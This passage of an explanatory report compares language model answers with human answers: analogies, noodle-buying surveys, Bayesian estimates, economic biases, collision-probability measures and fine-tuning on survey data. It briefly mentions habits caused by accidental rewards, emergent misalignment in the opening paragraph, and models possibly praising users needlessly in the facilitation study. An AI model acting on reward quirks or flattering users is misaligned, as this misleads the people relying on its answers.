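These habits look alike from the outside but need different remedies. If an accidental reward caused a habit, removing the reward should stop it from growing, though the example of GPT-5.5 suggests that it can persist once a model's answers are in the training data. If a small set of stories caused the lighthouses, changing the reward might do little, and developers would have to remove those stories or add others. Unreadable reasoning comes from the absence of any reward for clarity, so developers would have to add one and might lose some accuracy. In emergent misalignment, the model applies what it learned too widely, so penalizing changes in its behavior outside the trained task can help even if the training examples stay the same.

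A single habit can have more than one of these causes. The mentions of goblins began with a reward, spread beyond the setting the reward was meant for, and then returned through the training data. For "delve" and "nuanced", the cause could be the raters' preferences or the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward couldn't separate the two because they compared Llama only before and after all its fine-tuning. OLMo's developers release a version from every stage, so counting the same words in each version's answers would show at which stage that model starts using them more.

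## How large is the measured gap from human answers, and can it be closed?

Measuring how far a model's answers in general are from people's requires people's answers to the same questions. Counting the goblins or lighthouses in a model's answers can reveal a habit, but not the size of this gap. Several studies from 2026 compare model and human answers, on subjects including word puzzles and instant noodles.

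### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the gap, researchers should ask people and the model the same question in the same words, and they have to ask the model many times. They then need to compare how the answers are distributed as well as the average. If half the shoppers in a study buy one pack of noodles and the other half buy five, a model that always buys three matches their average but doesn't behave like any of them.

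No model will match a sample of people exactly, because two samples of people don't match each other exactly. If a question divides the public evenly, two random samples of 100 people will differ by nearly six percentage points on average. A model that is five points away from one sample may therefore be as close as we could expect. To allow for this, researchers can split the human answers at random into two halves and use the difference between them as the standard for the model.

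Measuring the gap also requires human answers that people wrote themselves. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 paid online participants about drones and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged anyone who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using a language model. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A researcher who recruits on a site with such a high rate could end up comparing a language model mostly with answers written by language models. Data collected before chat assistants existed avoid this problem.

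### The most common answer is too common

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers to analogies with those of six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The human answers came from a 2020 study in which people completed 846 analogies, such as "beggar is to poverty as child is to what?", giving about 31 answers to each. The models completed the same analogies 40 times each. The most common answer made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models', even though the researchers had left out answers that only one person gave.

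Sampling settings explain part of this difference. The four open models used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which could raise a one-token answer's share from 64% to at most 71% (0.64 / 0.9). The two OpenAI models ran with their default settings, and their answers were also less varied than people's.

The researchers measured how close the answers were in meaning, using the same kind of similarity score as the Artificial Hivemind study. Two random halves of the human answers scored 0.90 on average against each other, while the models scored between 0.78 and 0.83 against the human answers. So the models were fairly close to people, but none was as close as people were to one another.

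Five of the six models also gave slightly better analogies than people on average. Other people rated the analogies from 1 to 7, and these models scored 0.08 to 0.18 points higher. This advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, and two models then did slightly worse than people. The models had scored higher mainly because they left out people's weaker answers, much as the chess model gained by leaving out blunders.

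Some of the models' answers may still have been better than anything the participants thought of. Of 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same analogy. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", "shock" scored 6.4 and the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.6. But only eight to ten people rated each analogy, so some of these answers probably scored higher by chance. Others may be missing from the human answers only because 31 is a small sample.

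### The average without the spread

Models sometimes get the average nearly right but miss most of the variation. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished survey from 2010, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The survey asked 52 Koreans in their twenties to imagine shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon for one of three brands. For each promotion, they answered whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions in the role of these respondents.

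The researchers compared the models with a simple prediction that pools all the human answers to a question and assumes the same mix of answers for every promotion. The table shows the errors of the best model for each question and of the pooled prediction.

| | Measure of error | Best of ten models | Pooled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy | Percentage points | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Which brand | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.014 | 0.074 |
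| How many packs | Wasserstein distance | 1.47 | 0.64 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with an equal mixture of both, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. MAUVE makes the same comparison at one point on its curve. Wasserstein distance is how many packs answers would have to change by, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example, the model that always buys three packs has a distance of 2 from the shoppers, because every answer has to change by two packs.

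The models did best on brands. Five of the ten models beat the pooled prediction, and for seven of the ten, the changes from one promotion to another correlated with people's at more than 0.8. It helped that each prompt included the respondent's own brand preferences as percentages. Four models answered yes every time to whether to buy, while people answered yes about 95% of the time.

No model beat the pooled prediction on the number of packs. Qwen3-VL-8B was the best model judged by averages alone, missing people's averages by 0.7 packs, but its Wasserstein distance was 1.81, nearly three times that of the pooled prediction.

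The pooled prediction has an advantage, though, because it uses the respondents' own answers. Moon and colleagues also note that the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so a prediction that ignores the promotions is hard to beat. The models might have compared better if the promotions had been stronger.

A model can even lose the spread entirely. In Vitali and Banaji (2026), *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated the chance that each was the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. By Bayes' rule,

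new odds = old odds × (share of doctors who perform surgery) / (share of nurses who do)

Suppose a person is equally likely to be a doctor or a nurse, and 50% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. If we learn that the person performs surgery, the odds that they are a doctor become 50 to 1, or a 98% chance. The models' estimates were close to the rule and to those of 294 people from an earlier study. But in at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the new odds infinite. When Claude had to estimate these shares first, it gave a 100% chance in all 210 replies.

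### Answers that people wouldn't give

The answers in the drone survey also differed in content. One open question asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The answers that Xu and Malkin suspected of coming from language models named a median of four themes, such as deleting the data, while the other answers named a median of one. The suspected answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12. But they were more similar to one another in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35.

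When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 participants under suspicion chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. The other 153 more often named someone close to them or a performer such as Taylor Swift.

The comparison between people and models is imperfect because nobody knows which models the participants used or how much they edited the output. About 41 of the 46 were also on Mechanical Turk, while most of the other participants were on Prolific, so some of the differences could come from the sites. The result for the number of themes is probably more reliable than most of the others, since someone filling in a survey for about a dollar has little reason to write a four-part answer by hand.

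People and models can also disagree about when to step into a discussion. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave ten researchers in computational social science and six open models 721 short excerpts from discussions. They asked whether a facilitator, whose job is to keep a discussion constructive, should step in to encourage or correct someone. Most of the researchers usually preferred that the facilitator say nothing, while the models favored intervening much more often.

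In 36 excerpts (5%), no person agreed with the majority of the models. In the five most extreme cases, people were telling stories or sharing views without much conflict. In one discussion about gender and work, a speaker mentioned an aviation high school. The researchers saw nothing there that needed a facilitator, but the models may have treated the excerpt as an opportunity for praise. Part of the reason might be that chat models learn to encourage their users, though the researchers didn't test this.

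The 5% figure counts only complete disagreement, so it understates how often the models differed from most people. However, the models' tendency to favor intervention depends on the task. When Tsirmpas and colleagues had models predict whether a real facilitator had spoken next, a small version of OLMo nearly always predicted yes, while a larger Qwen model identified only about 10% of the real interventions.

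### Human biases in economic choices

Models also share some of people's inconsistencies, as they did in the scenarios about soup and stoves. In a pair of questions by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people first imagine that they have received $1,000 and can either take another $500 for certain or toss a coin for another $1,000 or nothing. Most take the $500. They then imagine that they have received $2,000 and can either lose $500 for certain or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most now toss the coin, although both questions offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

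Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models 16 questions from this tradition, 100 times each. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy (the idea that tails is due after a run of heads). The table shows how many questions each main model answered in a given way most of the time.

| | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
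|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Both tendencies were weaker in older models. Claude 2 was human-like on only one of the preference questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was rational on only two of the belief questions. The researchers conjecture that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help models form correct beliefs. That would make sense, because a question about a coin has a correct answer, while a dislike of risk is partly a matter of taste.

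"Human-like" here means matching the most common irrational answer among people, so a model that gives this answer 100 times out of 100 counts as human-like even if a third of people answered differently. Some of the questions are more than 40 years old and appear in many textbooks, so the models' training data may include descriptions of how people answered them. The models all date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

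Earlier research on the hospital example found that people who thought the surgeon was more likely to be the man still judged someone else who said so to be unintelligent and immoral. According to Vitali and Banaji, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same inconsistency more strongly than people did.

### Counting matching answers

These studies use different measures, which makes it hard to say whether one gap is larger than another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proposes a simple measure of variety that works for many kinds of answer. It is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same:

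C = Σ p(x)²

If 60% of people say tea, 30% coffee and 10% cocoa, the collision probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Dividing 1 by this gives about 2.2, so people's answers are as varied as an even split among about 2.2 drinks.

The researchers then divide the model's collision probability by people's. A model that always says tea has a collision probability of 1 and a ratio of 1 / 0.46, or 2.2. A model that gives each drink a third of the time has a ratio of 0.72. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. To calculate the human figure from a survey, the researchers compare each respondent only with other respondents. Otherwise, ten people who all gave different answers would seem to agree 10% of the time, because each would also be compared with themselves.

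The ratio doesn't reflect which answers people give. A model that answers cocoa 60% of the time, tea 30% and coffee 10% has a ratio of exactly 1, although it is wrong about what people like to drink. Anyone using the ratio also needs a measure that compares the answers themselves, such as KL divergence.

The two measures are connected. The researchers prove that

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √D(people‖model)

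where D is the KL divergence with people's distribution first. A collision is an event, namely that two answers match, and two distributions can't disagree about the probability of any event by more than their total variation distance. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For pairs of independent answers, the KL divergence is twice as large as for single answers, so the factor of two cancels the half.

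For example, the model that gave tea 0.9, coffee 0.08 and cocoa 0.02 has a collision probability of 0.82, which is 0.36 higher than people's. Its KL divergence is 0.31, and the square root of that is 0.56, so the difference is well within the bound.

Supervised fine-tuning lowers this same KL divergence, so a model that learns people's answers well enough must also vary its answers about as much as people do, which reduces any mode collapse or over-dispersion. The theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes.

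### Errors in either direction

Random errors from fine-tuning on limited data make answers slightly more alike, even when the errors cancel out on average. Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a question, so the collision probability (the chance that two random answers match) is 0.5. Fine-tuning on small samples might produce a model that splits 60 to 40 half the time and one that splits 40 to 60 the other half. The average split is still even, but both models have a collision probability of 0.52.

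A model that starts out too undecided instead gives answers that are too varied, until training makes it more decisive. If people split 80 to 20 and the model splits 60 to 40, its collision probability (the chance that two answers match) is 0.52, while theirs is 0.68.

The researchers checked this by training 10,000 small models, starting from random parameters, on an invented language whose true probabilities they knew. With the least data, the models' next-token predictions were too varied, but at most larger sample sizes they were not varied enough. Imperfect learning can therefore cause mode collapse on this scale without raters or rewards.

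### Training on people's answers

To find out how much human data is enough, the researchers used answers from three large surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They fine-tuned four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt described a group by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The researchers then compared the model's answer probabilities with the answers of at least 60 people from that group.

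Before training on individual people's survey answers, three of the four models had median ratios of human to model variation between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were about one third to two thirds as varied as people's. The gap was largest on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. After training on about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey.

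Training on a small amount of human data can widen the gap. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started with the ratio closest to 1. Early in its training on the General Social Survey, the ratio rose to 2.2, and it fell only with more examples. A developer who stopped after a few hundred answers might conclude that fine-tuning on human data doesn't work.

The improvement also held for people whose answers the models had not seen. This is an easier test than predicting answers to a new question. It is also less useful, because a company that already has thousands of answers to a question has little need for a model's predictions. The paper cites a more encouraging result by Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned one model on 1,000 survey records and found that its overall results became more realistic on other surveys too.

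Computer programs need a different measure, because two people almost never write exactly the same one. The researchers converted each program into a tree that represents its structure, ignoring comments and variable names. They then counted how many parts they would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (total number of parts in both trees)

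Two trees with 20 and 30 parts that differ by 10 changes have a similarity of 0.8. The average similarity between two programs for the same problem replaces the collision probability.

The same four models wrote 32 Python programs for each of 2,647 problems, and the researchers compared these with programs by people. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models' programs were too similar to one another, and both Qwen models' programs were too varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models closer to 1.

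Part of the over-dispersion may have come from the models' mistakes. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. There are many more ways to get a program wrong than right, so frequent failures could make a model's programs look more varied than the human ones. For one model before fine-tuning, the researchers could calculate a ratio for only 986 problems.

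Training on human decisions also helped with online discussions, though less. Tsirmpas and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a much smaller language model that classifies text, to predict when real facilitators would speak. It found 56% of their interventions, and 40% of the interventions it predicted were real. It was far from reliable, but it avoided the extremes of the models without this training that predicted an intervention nearly always or almost never.

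None of these studies tested what happens when a developer then trains the model on preferences or rewards. In OLMo, both stages came after supervised fine-tuning and reduced variety, so the order of training could matter a great deal.

### Persona prompts

A persona prompt, which might tell the model that it is a 45-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree, takes much less computation than fine-tuning. But the survey prompts already included such descriptions, and three of the four models still had ratios of 1.6 or more. GPT-4o's answers to the Pew questions were also far from the real results when it answered as imaginary Americans.

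Personas can even hide the problem. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men agree with a statement. A model that always answers yes as a woman and no as a man will get the overall result right, at 50%, but it widens the gap between women and men from 40 percentage points to 100. Within each group, people's collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and the model's is 1, for a ratio of 1.7. Comparing overall percentages would miss this error, but it can be found by measuring variety within groups, as the survey experiment did.

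The format of a persona makes some difference. In the noodle survey, the correlation between the models' answers and people's, averaged over all the models, was 0.80 when the prompt listed a respondent's characteristics as labelled fields and 0.72 when it described them in sentences. Asking for reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.76 when models answered directly to 0.72 when they reasoned freely first and 0.69 when they followed a set structure. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits a model to the answer it supports, which leaves less room for variation.

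These effects are fairly small, and the choice of model may matter more. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked open models for the probabilities of different travel destinations and found larger differences between sizes of Llama than between personas or wordings.

Researchers can also assign a role to make a model's answers less human-like. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, the models' answers became modestly more rational and less human-like on both preferences and beliefs. Giving the models more information that should have helped them avoid the biases didn't reduce those biases.

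Asking a model for the overall percentages in one reply avoids personas, but it can't simulate a conversation between voters or test a questionnaire with follow-up questions.

### When a typical answer is better

Closing the gap isn't always a good idea. People's answers to the analogies were more varied partly because they included more weak ones. Training a model to match them would probably lower the average rating of its answers, which wouldn't help someone who wants a good analogy for a textbook. But a psychologist choosing questions for an experiment would want the weak answers too, because real participants will give them.

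An investor who asks a model for advice should get the same answer whether the question describes the outcomes as gains or losses. But an economist who wants to predict how investors will react to a new pension scheme needs a model that makes people's mistakes about as often as people do. If the model always made the most common mistake, its predictions would be wrong for investors who don't make that mistake.

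One model may be able to both simulate people and answer users' questions. The survey experiment used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer can use the additional parameters only when simulating people.

Someone brainstorming would want answers as varied as people's and as good as the model's best, so neither target is quite right. A group of people will offer several different ideas, including some poor ones, while a model may offer a good idea and then repeat it. The collision ratio can't show whether answers meet both goals, because it doesn't measure quality.

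In some tasks, whether an answer is right depends partly on what people would do. There is no objective test, like a chess rating or a proof check, for whether a facilitator should interrupt a discussion, and the researchers who judged the excerpts often disagreed. A facilitator that praises every neutral comment fails mainly because it would irritate the people in the discussion.
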